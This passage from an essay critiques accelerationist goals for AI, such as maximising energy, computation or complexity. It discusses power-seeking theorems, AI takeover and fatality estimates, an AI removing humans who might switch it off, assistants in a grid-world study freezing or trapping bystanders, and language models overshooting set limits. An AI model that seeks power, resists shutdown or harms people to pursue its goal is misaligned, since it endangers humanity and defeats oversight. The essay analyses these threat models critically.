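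In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) tries to solve this problem by counting only information that helps a system predict and control what matters to it. In one example, an agent has to learn which of two actions will keep it going, and each clue comes with an irrelevant bit. An agent that memorizes only the irrelevant bit stores as much information and dissipates as much energy as one that learns the rule, but it has no useful structure. The distinction is sensible, but Djordjevic concedes that what counts as success is "a parameter of the framework, not something derived from physics alone", so somebody still has to decide what the intelligence should be for.

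### The ablest mind, the most minds or the most computation

"More intelligence in the universe" could mean that the smartest mind gets smarter, that there are more minds, or that machines do more computing in total. Vidal and Delahaye raise a similar problem for complexity. They list several possible goals, including raising the best component, the worst component, or the sum of all components. They say there are arguments for each and leave the choice open.

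An AI that wanted the most capable mind possible might prefer a compact, well-cooled machine to one that filled the solar system. A signal moving at the speed of light takes about 0.04 seconds to cross the Earth's diameter, but more than six minutes to cross a swarm as wide as Mercury's orbit. A mind spread that widely would have trouble thinking quickly as a whole. A compact machine might require much less of the planet, but it could still be disastrous for anyone who lived nearby.

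An AI that maximized the number of minds would first need a definition of a mind. If the engineer defined a mind as anything that can pass a certain test, the AI would look for the machine that could pass using the least material and energy, and copy it as many times as it could. If each machine needed only a hundredth of a watt, 2,000 of them could run on the 20 watts that one human brain uses. The AI would have no reason to give any of them friends or a sense of humor. If the engineer also required every mind to be different, the AI could give each one a different serial number to remember.

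Verdon's "ultimate good" is a total, and the simplest way for an AI to measure it would be to count computing operations. But computation isn't the same as intelligence, since a chip that adds one and one all day performs plenty of operations. An AI told to maximize operations could spend all of them on trivial sums like this.

It would also need far more matter than an energy maximizer, because computers are bulkier than energy collectors, which can be thin. A full rack of Nvidia's AI servers from 2025 weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts, so each kilogram uses nearly 90 watts. At that rate, using all the Sun's power would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ kilograms of computers, 13 times the mass of Mercury and almost three quarters of the mass of the Earth. If half of a planet's material were usable, Mercury, Venus and Mars together would provide only about 2.9 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so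 the AI would have a strong reason to take the Earth apart too.

Lighter computers would reduce the amount of material the AI needed from planets. More efficient ones, such as those built with Verdon's chips, would increase it, because they use fewer watts per kilogram and the AI could run more of them on the same sunlight. If they used a tenth of the power but weighed the same, the AI would need ten times as much material.

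Living things make up less than a billionth of the Earth's mass, so their atoms would add almost nothing to the material the AI could use. It would destroy the biosphere to get at the matter beneath it.

### Landauer's limit and the argument for waiting

Some of this computing must release heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings. Erasure resets the memory to 0, whether it held a 0 or a 1. The number of possible states, W in Boltzmann's formula, therefore falls from two to one, and the memory loses k ln 2 of entropy. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

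Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvins, about room temperature. Today's chips use many thousands of times more energy per operation. At the limit, the Sun's output could power 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second.

Only operations that lose information have to dissipate this minimum energy. If a computer multiplies two numbers and keeps one of them with the answer, it can divide to recover the other. Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle do all its work in such reversible steps, save the answer and then run backwards to clear its memory. It would still need to erase bits when it corrected errors, because nobody can predict where errors will occur.

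Perrier assumes that a system's intelligence can be at most some fixed multiple of the number of bits it erases. If that is right, the number of erasures limits how intelligent a system can be, but erasing more bits doesn't necessarily make it more intelligent. For example, a machine could erase any number of bits by repeatedly filling its memory with random digits and wiping it, without becoming intelligent.

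The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase 110 times as many bits at 2.7 kelvins, the present temperature of empty space, as at room temperature. In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued that a civilization that wanted as much computing as possible should wait for the universe to get even colder. The expansion of space is cooling the radiation that fills it, and in something over a trillion years that radiation should approach a floor of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. A joule saved until then would erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as one used in space today. The three researchers suggested this might be why we see no aliens, who could be dormant until the universe is colder.

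An AI that accepted this argument would want to put out the Sun, or take it apart and store the hydrogen, before going dormant for a trillion years, so it wouldn't leave the Earth undisturbed. The Sun turns more than four million tonnes of its mass into light every second, and the AI would consider nearly all of that light wasted.

Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that Sandberg and his colleagues had made a mistake in the waiting argument by assuming that a computer can get rid of its entropy only by releasing heat into the background radiation of space. A computer can also transfer entropy to anything that isn't yet at its maximum entropy, such as a long tape of blank memory. It can swap an unwanted random bit for a 0 from the tape, and in principle the swap needn't release any heat. The number of bits it can clear this way depends on how much blank tape there is, not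 on the temperature of the sky.

The universe today has plenty of matter that can take up entropy, and a computer can erase a bit at any time by adding one bit of entropy to that matter. The black hole at the center of our galaxy already has a temperature of around 10⁻¹⁴ kelvins, by Stephen Hawking's formula, so an engineer who could send waste heat into it would have a far colder heat sink than the night sky.

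I think the reply succeeds. Background temperature may matter in the very distant future, when other places to put entropy have run out, but it gives an AI no general reason to delay computing. People therefore can't count on a computation maximizer to wait a trillion years before its activity affects them.

### Would a complexity maximizer keep a rainforest?

Under some measures of complexity, a maximizer would have reason to replace a rainforest, despite its enormous number of species, each with a long history and many connections to the others. A square meter of rainforest holds roughly 35 kilograms of dry plant matter and captures perhaps 3 or 4 watts by photosynthesis, so its energy rate density is about 0.1 watts per kilogram. The server rack's is nearly 900 times as high. The forest would also have higher Kolmogorov complexity if it were turned into hot gas.

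Maximizing logical depth would protect the biosphere much more at first. Vidal and Delahaye argue that endangered species deserve special care because nobody could recover their complexity after extinction. They contrast destroying one of a hundred copies of a book with destroying the last one. An AI that maximized depth would also protect endangered species, and would stop loggers from clearing land it hadn't yet studied.

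But the same reasoning makes a forest less valuable once the AI has a copy. If the AI counts the depth of everything together, two identical books are worth hardly more than one, and a living species is worth hardly more than a complete record of it. If a forest had three million species, with a billion letters of DNA each at two bits a letter, the genomes would take up 750 terabytes and fit on a few dozen hard drives. Recording the animals' brains and behavior, and the position of every root, would take far more space, but an AI with a planet's worth of computers would probably have room for it.

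Vidal and Delahaye offer the good reply that people should also protect whatever *creates* complexity. A living forest, unlike a file, is still evolving. They also note that apparently useless information can matter later, so an AI that wasn't sure its record was complete would have a reason to wait.

But the AI would compare the forest with other uses of the land. Solar panels on that square meter might produce 40 watts of electricity, about ten times what the plants capture, and the computers they powered could simulate evolution much faster than it happens in nature. Vidal and Delahaye note that compiling large tables of prime numbers was valuable work in the nineteenth century, but computers can now generate primes so quickly that storing the tables just takes up space, and good management requires deleting them. Once the AI could simulate the forest accurately, it might apply the same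 reasoning and clear the living one.

If the AI instead counted each copy separately, it would not need the record, but the forest would be no safer. The AI would look for the object with the most depth per unit of matter and energy, then cover the ground with copies of it. That object is more likely to be a table of program running times than a rainforest.

An accelerationist could say that this is a silly way to value complexity, and that she wants the world to keep producing new and surprising things. A biologist might agree with her and still be horrified by the archive. Asking them whether anything would be lost if the last jaguar died after the AI had made a perfect record of it could show where they disagree. If the accelerationist says yes, she cares about the jaguar's life as well as its complexity, and she would need to tell the AI so before it acted.

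## Would such an AI have any reason to keep humans and other life?

An AI that wanted only energy, entropy or computation would decide whether to keep humans and other species by working out whether it could get more of that quantity with them or without them. It would have no ill will toward them. It might keep them because they need few resources, because people could work or trade, because living things are interesting, or because people could fight back.

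### Why so many goals call for power

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and surviving. For example, a robot that sorts mail and a robot that paints fences both need power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that most intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

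*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always takes the best route. The paper examines which route is best under most ways of assigning the rewards. Suppose a robot can let its owner switch it off for good, or stay on and settle in either of two rooms. There are six ways to give these three outcomes rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and "off" gets the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, a robot maximizing its long-run average reward should stay on. With 1,000 rooms, it should let its owner switch it off under only one assignment in 1,001.

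The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes the smaller set of options best, exchanging that set's rewards with those of a matching part of the larger set makes the larger set best. The larger set is therefore best at least half the time. Turner and colleagues define power as roughly the average reward an agent could get across many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end is worth 1/2 on average. A choice of two states is worth 2/3, because the agent takes the better one, and a choice of 99 is worth 0.99.

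The theorem covers agents that act perfectly in a finite world they can see completely, and real AI systems rarely come close. It also counts every assignment of rewards equally, whereas engineers try to pick rewards that lead to good behavior. For example, a robot that gets its highest reward for switching off will switch off rather than seek power. Turner and colleagues suspect that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from others.

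### A force that keeps options open

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, gave a similar idea a thermodynamic form that should appeal to accelerationists. They imagined a force that pushes a system towards states with the widest variety of possible futures:

F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

S_c is the entropy of all the paths the system could take from its present state, X, over the next τ seconds. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which that entropy rises fastest, and T_c sets the strength of the force.

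The researchers simulated the force in four simple systems. In the first, a particle in a box moved to the center, where it was farthest from the walls. In the second, a cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it, because from there the pole can easily swing to any other angle. In the third, a puzzle based on experiments with chimpanzees and crows, a disc too big to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it and freed a third disc inside. In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments pulled opposite ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach. According to Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, they suggested that intelligent behavior comes from an impulse to seize control of future events.

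But the researchers built the force into the simulations and chose which objects it would push. In the string puzzle, they also set the weights and drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone. The clever behavior appeared only if the force was strong enough and was calculated from possible futures over a long enough period. So the simulations show that keeping options open can produce clever behavior, but not that nature favors it.

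An AI driven this way might not be kind to living things either. The force depends on the number of possible paths for everything in the system, so freeing a trapped disc scores well. Freeing a trapped jaguar would score no better than releasing a cloud of gas with as many possible paths.

### What happens to bystanders

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI that helps one person takes control away from another. They generated 400 five-by-five grid worlds, each with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. Simple programs played the user and the bystander, who kept heading for goal squares.

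The researchers measured a person's control by how much their next three moves affect what happens. If four equally likely choices lead to four different outcomes, the person has two bits of control. Someone boxed into a corner, whose choices all lead to the same outcome, has none.

Some assistants learned to increase the user's control, and others learned to guess the user's goal and help with it. The bystander's control had no effect on the assistants' rewards. The table shows how often, across 100 layouts per row, the bystander ended up with less control than under an assistant that acted at random.

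| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's control | Helping with the user's guessed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two kinds of assistant is statistically significant only in the last two rows. Greater ability didn't always mean greater harm. Yang and colleagues think an assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

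One assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner and a rescue would have gained the assistant nothing. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when it tried to move near the user.

The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant equally for both people's control. They looked at 106 layouts in which an assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's control. The new reward increased the bystander's control in 52 percent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user collected less reward.

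It is hard to keep out of anyone's way in a world of 25 squares, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how often a superhuman AI would harm people on Earth. But they show that an AI can take away someone's control without having any goal that concerns them.

### When would it have enough?

For most machines, resources are a means to something else, and beyond some point having more hardly helps. Once a robot has painted a fence, it could use extra resources only for small improvements, such as checking again for missed spots. For an energy maximizer, resources are the final goal, so a second star is worth as much as the first. An entropy maximizer would seek matter so that it could drop it into black holes, and a computation maximizer would seek both energy and matter. We don't need Turner's theorem to predict that these AIs would seek resources, and they would never have enough.

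Engineers could try to build a limit into the AI's goal, as O'Neill and colleagues propose with "satisficing". Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to this approach in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. By his reasoning, an AI that wants at least 10¹⁴ watts has no reason not to build a second AI that wants as much power as possible, since the second would surely deliver 10¹⁴ watts. He also expects companies to replace any AI that stops early with a more profitable one. Engineers could meet the first objection by setting a maximum that also covers every machine the AI builds, but they would still have to get the AI to adopt it.

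In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested how well language models handle limits of this kind. They had two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, play four number games, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. In one game, the model had to keep two levels close to a target of 100, much as a body regulates its temperature. At each step it chose how much to add to each level, and then the levels moved up or down at random. The prompt explained the rules, and the model saw a separate score for each goal.

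Both models did well with only one level to manage, but with two they often went wrong after doing well for dozens of steps. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept raising the amount it added to one level, eventually to 325, and finished almost 11,000 above the target. In another game, which rewarded balance between two totals, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten of its units into one goal at every step from 11 to 100. By the last step, those ten units earned about 0.9 points, but they would have earned 6.3 in the other goal.

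Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble the behavior of a runaway maximizer. But GPT-4o mini would have stopped if it had really been maximizing its score, because it was losing about 110,000 points a step for overshooting the target and gaining at most 325 for what it added. One explanation they suggest is that the models fell into copying their own earlier answers.

They present selected runs without an overall failure rate, and some runs went well throughout. Both models are also much weaker than today's best. So we can learn little from the tests about what a superhuman AI would want, but they show that a model can understand a limit, keep to it for a while and then ignore it.

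### Would it spare a little sunlight?

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would spare the Earth only if it wanted to, even if doing so took very little from it. He is answering a claim he says accelerationists often make, that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an AI building a Dyson swarm would lose very little by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach it. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't necessarily hand over.

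This is clearly right about a strict maximizer. Closing the gap would take no more material per watt than building the rest of the swarm, so the AI will close it if there is nothing to gain by leaving it open.

Researchers disagree about whether a real AI would be so single-minded. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, a forum post, summarizes the case made by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He thinks AI may well turn out at least somewhat nice, as humans are somewhat nice to animals. People treat many animals badly, but they also spend money on protecting them. Some conservation charities each spend more than a millionth of the world's yearly income, which is a little over $100 million.

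An AI that cared even less than that might still spare the Earth. By leaving the gap, it would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. If it valued a living Earth at even a billionth of the Sun's output, it would leave the gap open. If it expected to collect the light of 100 billion stars, the loss would be less than 10⁻²⁰ of the total.

The AI would also lose some time if it had to build around people. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month. The Sun should keep shining for five billion years, and a month is about one 60-billionth of that.

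The *Notes* put the chance that AIs that seized power would have some small motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent, including the hope of payment from others who care about humans, such as aliens. But the AIs might be in too much of a hurry to act on that motive, or never get round to it, and killing people might help them take over. Overall, the *Notes* estimate a 25 percent chance of human extinction after a takeover and an expected death toll of about half of all people. A reader who accepted the outline of the argument put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 percent. All these numbers are guesses, made without data that could settle the matter.

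The two sides needn't disagree about an AI that cares only about energy. A reply to the forum post points out that an AI with no concern for human welfare would be nice to people only because of trade, threats or compromise, and people would be too weak to make much use of these. An AI whose values were partly right might leave the gap. Accelerationists who hope for Christiano's slight kindness therefore need an AI with some concern for people, which the goal of capturing energy doesn't include.

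A commenter on *On eating the Sun* finds it baffling how casually people discuss dismantling the Sun, and expects that most people would want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies. If the AI wanted the Sun's hydrogen as well as its light, leaving the Sun alone for the Earth's sake would mean giving up nearly everything it wanted from the solar system. But it could take the Sun apart and light the Earth with a fusion lamp, which would burn less than 300 kilograms of hydrogen a second. An AI with any concern for the Earth could easily spare that much.

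### Could people pay their way?

People might offer the AI something in return for keeping them. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with hot dogs and buns. In Freedonia, ten hot dogs take 6 hours of work and fifteen buns take 4. In Sylvania, either batch takes 10 hours. Suppose each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia must work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

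But this comparison assumes that Sylvania keeps its land. Freedonia might gain even more by taking that land, and Ricardo's arithmetic doesn't rule that out.

Feeding one person takes about 2,000 square meters of cropland, where solar panels might produce an average of 80 kilowatts. An AI that needed the land would have to find her work more useful than that power. Her physical labor wouldn't be enough, since she could produce only about 75 watts. Her thinking would be enough today, because Verdon guesses that a leading AI model needs about a megawatt. But if his chips become 10,000 times as efficient, the same model will run on 100 watts, and the land that feeds her could power 800 copies of it.

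An AI that could put its panels in a desert or in space would have no immediate need for a farmer's field, so people might remain useful for a long time. But that protection would weaken as the AI improved. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, points out that the number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented. People had nothing against horses but no longer had much work for them. Soares thinks we keep cows largely because we can't yet turn their matter into something we would rather have.

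*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a more hopeful essay, argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. That may be true while each side can seriously harm the other. But if people were much weaker than the AI, its indifference would protect them only as long as it had no use for their land or sunlight.

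### Are people too interesting to destroy?

When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in 2023, he proposed making its AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He expected it to be "pro-humanity" because humanity is "much more interesting than not", and he called the Earth vastly more interesting than Mars. Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that scientists' interest in fruit flies seldom turns out well for the flies.

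Alexander suggests that a curious AI might make half of humanity happy and the other half miserable, as a control group. Or it might learn what it wanted to know about happy people and move on to something else. It might also scan everyone's brain, run simulations and get rid of the originals. Even if it preferred living subjects, it wouldn't need eight billion of them, since a good opinion poll of 1,000 people is accurate to within about three percentage points whether the country has a million people or a billion.

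In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that happy, healthy, free people are not a particularly efficient way to produce truths.

Alexander also gives a practical reason to build an AI that follows orders. Musk could order such an AI to be curious, then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. If he made curiosity its final goal, he might not be able to stop it.

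Curiosity could still lead an AI to delay destroying people, because not knowing what it might learn from them would give it a reason to wait. An energy maximizer would have less reason to wait, since it would study people only while this helped it get more energy, for example by letting it predict how they might try to stop it.

### What if people could fight back?

A war with humanity would be risky for an AI that people could still destroy. If attacking them carried a 1 percent chance of being destroyed, the AI would lose, on average, a hundredth of what it hoped to gain. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would mean giving up less than a billionth of that, so the AI would do better to make a deal. Redwood Research adds that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies while it was still gaining power.

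But the same ability to do harm gives the AI a reason to disarm people. Suppose the people it spared had one chance in a million of building a rival AI that would take half the Sun's output. The expected loss would be about 1,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the danger people posed could easily matter much more to a maximizer than the energy they used.

The AI might be able to disarm people without killing them, by taking away their chip factories and monitoring what they build. In a footnote, Soares argues that killing them would be easier than monitoring clever people who were trying to evade it. Whether that is true depends on how strong the AI is. Redwood Research thinks a weaker AI would be more likely to kill large numbers of people, because it would have more trouble staying in control. A much stronger one might be able to monitor everyone with little effort.

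A deal with the AI would be safe only as long as people could enforce it. If the AI expected to be invulnerable in twenty years, it could agree now, build up its strength and break the deal then. People would need some power over it that lasted beyond those twenty years.

Verdon's other goal, persistence, would make an AI especially sensitive to threats. Suppose an AI's only final goal were to maximize the chance that it will still exist in a billion years. That chance can't exceed 100 percent, so the AI wouldn't necessarily need ever more energy, and it might leave the Earth its sunlight. But it would never be certain of surviving. Even with a 99.9999 percent chance, it would still have reason to remove a risk of one in ten million, and a group of people who might switch it off could easily pose a risk that large.

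If the engineer told the AI to preserve civilization rather than itself, the result would depend on what the AI counted as civilization. An AI that counted only human civilization would try to keep people alive, though perhaps not free. One that also counted a society of machines could let people die out.

Verdon fears a war if AI systems come to care about preserving themselves. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, AI systems may do so without anyone giving them that goal, because surviving makes nearly every long-term goal easier to achieve.

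### Would other species share our fate?

The ways of saving people that use the fewest resources would save few other species. Yudkowsky calculates that all human bodies together run on about 800 billion watts. The Earth receives more than 200,000 times that much power as sunlight, which its forests and plankton depend on. Redwood Research therefore warns that an AI with a slight concern for people might keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. It might use even fewer resources by scanning their brains and running them as software. That could take about a trillionth of its resources, far less than preserving the Earth would.

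Most wild species would also be of no use to the AI. It might look after wheat and bees while it needed farmers to feed its workers, but it would have no such reason to protect tree frogs.

Current language models may also favour non-biological solutions to engineering problems. *Bioalignment* (2026) tested models with 50 prompts on materials, energy, manufacturing and algorithms, and they tended to prefer synthetic approaches to biological or biologically inspired ones. Further training on as few as half a million tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, shifted two small models towards biology without making them less capable. This is very weak evidence about how an AI would treat wildlife, because an engineer can copy spider silk without caring about spiders. But it suggests that developers can change such leanings with fairly little training.

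Wild species might be more likely to survive than people if the AI killed people because they were dangerous. Jaguars can't build a rival AI, so a persistence maximizer could wipe out humanity and leave the rainforest standing. An AI that valued living things for their novelty might also value unstudied beetles more than people, who have already written a great deal about themselves.

For a while, many wild animals might do better without us. Wolves and elk thrive in the abandoned land around Chernobyl, despite the radiation. But if the AI later captured all the Sun's light, the plants would die, and the elk and wolves would soon starve.

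## Would competition among many AIs protect people better than a single maximizer?

Accelerationists would keep any single AI from becoming strong enough to complete a Dyson swarm on its own. They want many AIs, owned by many people and firms, to compete with and restrain one another. This is their best reply to thought experiments about maximizers. It depends on the claims that competition finds better methods than central planning does and that rivals can keep each other from taking over.

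### The case for variety

In the interview with Hsu, Verdon uses computer science's distinction between exploration (trying new options) and exploitation (sticking with the best known one). A town with twenty bakeries will probably discover a better loaf sooner than a town whose council chooses one recipe. Verdon says free markets have "many walkers in the landscape of ideas", while a central authority, however clever, can take in only so much information.

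*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* adds that planners rely on crude models of chaotic systems, that information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and that one corrupt person at the top can misdirect everyone below. Verdon applies this to AI companies, saying that even if an honest person runs the leading laboratory, the power of its AI will attract people who want to take it over. If power is spread among many groups and an attacker captures one, the others keep working.

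Much of this is right, but the value of variety depends on who is harmed when experiments fail. Hsu suggests that people who fear AI would accept a lot of variety if the risk of disaster for humanity stayed very low. Verdon replies "you can't make that trade", because disruptive inventions also come from rare, unpredictable events. Yet drug companies make a similar trade whenever they test a new medicine on a few volunteers before selling it to millions. An investor can back 100 start-ups, lose 90 of them and still get rich, because each failure costs only the money put into it.

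Having more laboratories can increase the danger if one failure can kill everybody. Suppose each of 100 laboratories has a 0.1 percent chance a year of releasing an AI that kills everybody. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.5 percent a year. A single laboratory that was ten times as careless would have a 1 percent chance a year. It isn't necessarily the safer choice, because it might also become a tyranny. Spreading AI widely helps protect people from that, but it exposes them to the most careless laboratory.

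### What Fisher's theorem says

The *Notes* back the case for variety with the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. They say it shows that average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness here means how fast a type multiplies, and variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, shows what this leaves out:

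rate of change of average fitness = Var(f) + Σ pᵢ × (dfᵢ/dt)

Here pᵢ is type i's share of the population, and fᵢ is its growth rate. The first term is the effect of selection, as fast-growing types become more common. The second is the effect of changes in each type's own growth rate, for example when food runs out or competitors improve. The version in the *Notes* is correct only if the second term is zero.

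Suppose half the capital in a market belongs to firms that grow by 1 percent a year and half to firms that grow by 5 percent. Average growth is 3 percent, with a variance of 0.02², or 0.0004, so selection raises average growth by about 0.04 percentage points in the first year. But if the firms compete for the same customers as they grow, every firm's growth might fall by 0.04 points over that year, and the average would stay at 3 percent.

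Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, explains that Fisher meant his theorem to describe only the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) states the theorem the same way. If we hold the average effect of each gene constant, changes in gene frequencies raise average fitness by the additive genetic variance, roughly the part of the variation in fitness that offspring can inherit.

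Fisher expected the two effects to nearly cancel. Frank points out that a population that kept growing would overrun the world and one that kept shrinking would disappear, so average growth has to stay close to zero in the long run. When selection improves a population, its environment usually gets worse, mainly because its competitors have improved too.

Selection can even make everyone worse off. Suppose a short tree leaves 100 seedlings in a forest of short trees, while a tall tree there gets more light and leaves 120. In a forest of tall trees, a tall tree leaves only 80, because it puts so much wood into its trunk, and a short tree in the shade leaves 50. Tall trees always do better than their short neighbors, so they take over, and the average falls from 100 seedlings to 80.

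Baez concludes that variance in fitness may not cause progress, "but it does cause change". He proves that this variance equals the square of the speed at which a population's makeup changes, measured using information theory. Verdon makes a similar claim to Hsu, that variance limits how fast we can cross a "fitness landscape". But Baez's result doesn't determine the direction of change, so a varied population can move quickly towards deadlier viruses as well as better vaccines.

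Selection also reduces variety. Once the faster firms in the example hold 99 percent of the capital, the variance is about a twenty-fifth of what it was. Accelerationists who want variety to last therefore need a steady supply of new types, or some reason for old ones to survive.

### One better replicator

In July 2026 roon, an OpenAI employee who posts under that name, objected that one better replicator might take nearly all the energy. Suppose a new kind of AI starts with a millionth of the world's computing power and can double its computing power every month, while its rivals need two months. If it keeps that lead, it will have 99 percent of the total after about four and a half years. A world of many AIs could therefore become a world of one kind of AI, even if nobody planned it.

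The new AI might not keep its lead, because rivals could copy whatever made it successful and it might find fewer good opportunities as it spread. In nature, many species coexist because each does best in different conditions. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that diminishing returns can also favor cooperation. An agent with a large surplus loses little by sharing some of it with a needy neighbor, and may gain a lot if the neighbor helps it later. This is a good reason to expect some cooperation among AIs, but a weaker one to expect them to help people who could never help them in return.

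### Racing to the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson works out what competition might do to settlers in space. He assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, and that each colony decides for itself. He also assumes that unclaimed places go to whoever arrives first, because nobody can enforce property rights there, and that the expansion has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

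A colony lands at an "oasis", such as a star, gathers resources for a while, and then launches "seeds" to start new colonies. The number it can expect to arrive safely is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources available for seeds, C is the cost of each one, and A is the number that must set out for one to survive the trip. The colonists at the front are those with the highest average speed, counting the time they spend at each stop, among those who keep G at 1 or more.

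Suppose two families travel between stars ten light-years apart at a tenth of the speed of light, so each trip takes 100 years. The first family stays at each star for 100 years, long enough to send ten seeds that survive. The second leaves after 60 years, when it can send only one. After 8,000 years, the first family has traveled 400 light-years and the second 500. The second family reaches new stars sooner, though it has far fewer descendants.

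In Hanson's model, this pressure continues until, on average, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to start another colony. Any resources that could have supported more descendants or a pleasant life go into speed instead. Sturdy seeds become extremely valuable. If the danger is constant throughout a trip and one seed in a trillion survives, halving the danger raises survival to one in a million, so each sturdier seed is worth a million ordinary ones.

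Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use resources that support fast growth and ignore those that take too long to exploit. He suggests this might explain why a survey of 230 nearby stars found none with more than 1 percent of its light intercepted by nearby matter, even if colonists once passed through. The winners of this race would leave most of the starlight uncaptured, so competition wouldn't necessarily take civilization up the Kardashev scale, which is awkward for accelerationists.

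People on Earth couldn't count on the colonists leaving early, either. Hanson finds that, under some conditions, colonists should launch seeds only when growth at home begins to slow. By then, they might already have used up whatever on Earth supported rapid growth.

Hanson admits that his model assumes fixed technology, and that slower waves of colonists might later use what the first wave left behind. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make many short trips, so selection acts on them over many generations. Colonists who made a few very long trips would face less selection pressure. A civilization that wanted happy lives could also send its ships out first and build homes behind them, with little loss of speed. But its values would have to last through every generation at the front, where holding them brings no advantage. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) says that the outcome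 depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

### Would conscious minds win?

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes how competition might produce a rich, intelligent society in which nobody can feel anything. He imagines people who have copied their minds onto computers and begin to outsource mental work. One buys arithmetic from a specialist program, then language, and eventually pays an "executive-module" to make decisions about his life. Those who insist on doing all their own mental work are less efficient, and competitors who outsource it slowly replace them.

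In Bostrom's other scenario, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except dull work, because friendship and music no longer help anyone compete. He thinks advanced minds might not even need music to show off their abilities, as a peacock does with its tail, because they might hire auditors to check those abilities directly, which would take fewer resources.

People escape this kind of competition today partly because they have few children and raise them slowly. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly. If their population doubled every week, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks, so a thousandfold increase in wealth over that time would leave each mind about as poor as before.

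The *Notes* say we needn't worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligence because it would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage". The best evidence for such a disadvantage is that evolution produced conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness is useful or accompanies something useful. But Bostrom points out that minds like ours may be best only for beings made of neurons. Engineers can copy modules and connect parts of different minds in ways that evolution couldn't. Chess programs already beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious.

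Small differences in growth rates would matter over long periods. Suppose conscious and unconscious minds start in equal numbers, but consciousness slows growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. After 10,000 years, the unconscious minds will outnumber the conscious ones by about 22,000 to one. If consciousness speeds growth by the same amount, the ratio is reversed. Nobody knows whether consciousness slows growth or speeds it. Bostrom argues only that we have no good reason to trust evolution to preserve what we value. Even if the *Notes* are right and conscious minds win, those minds might be overworked machines, and humans might be extinct.

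### Losing influence without a takeover

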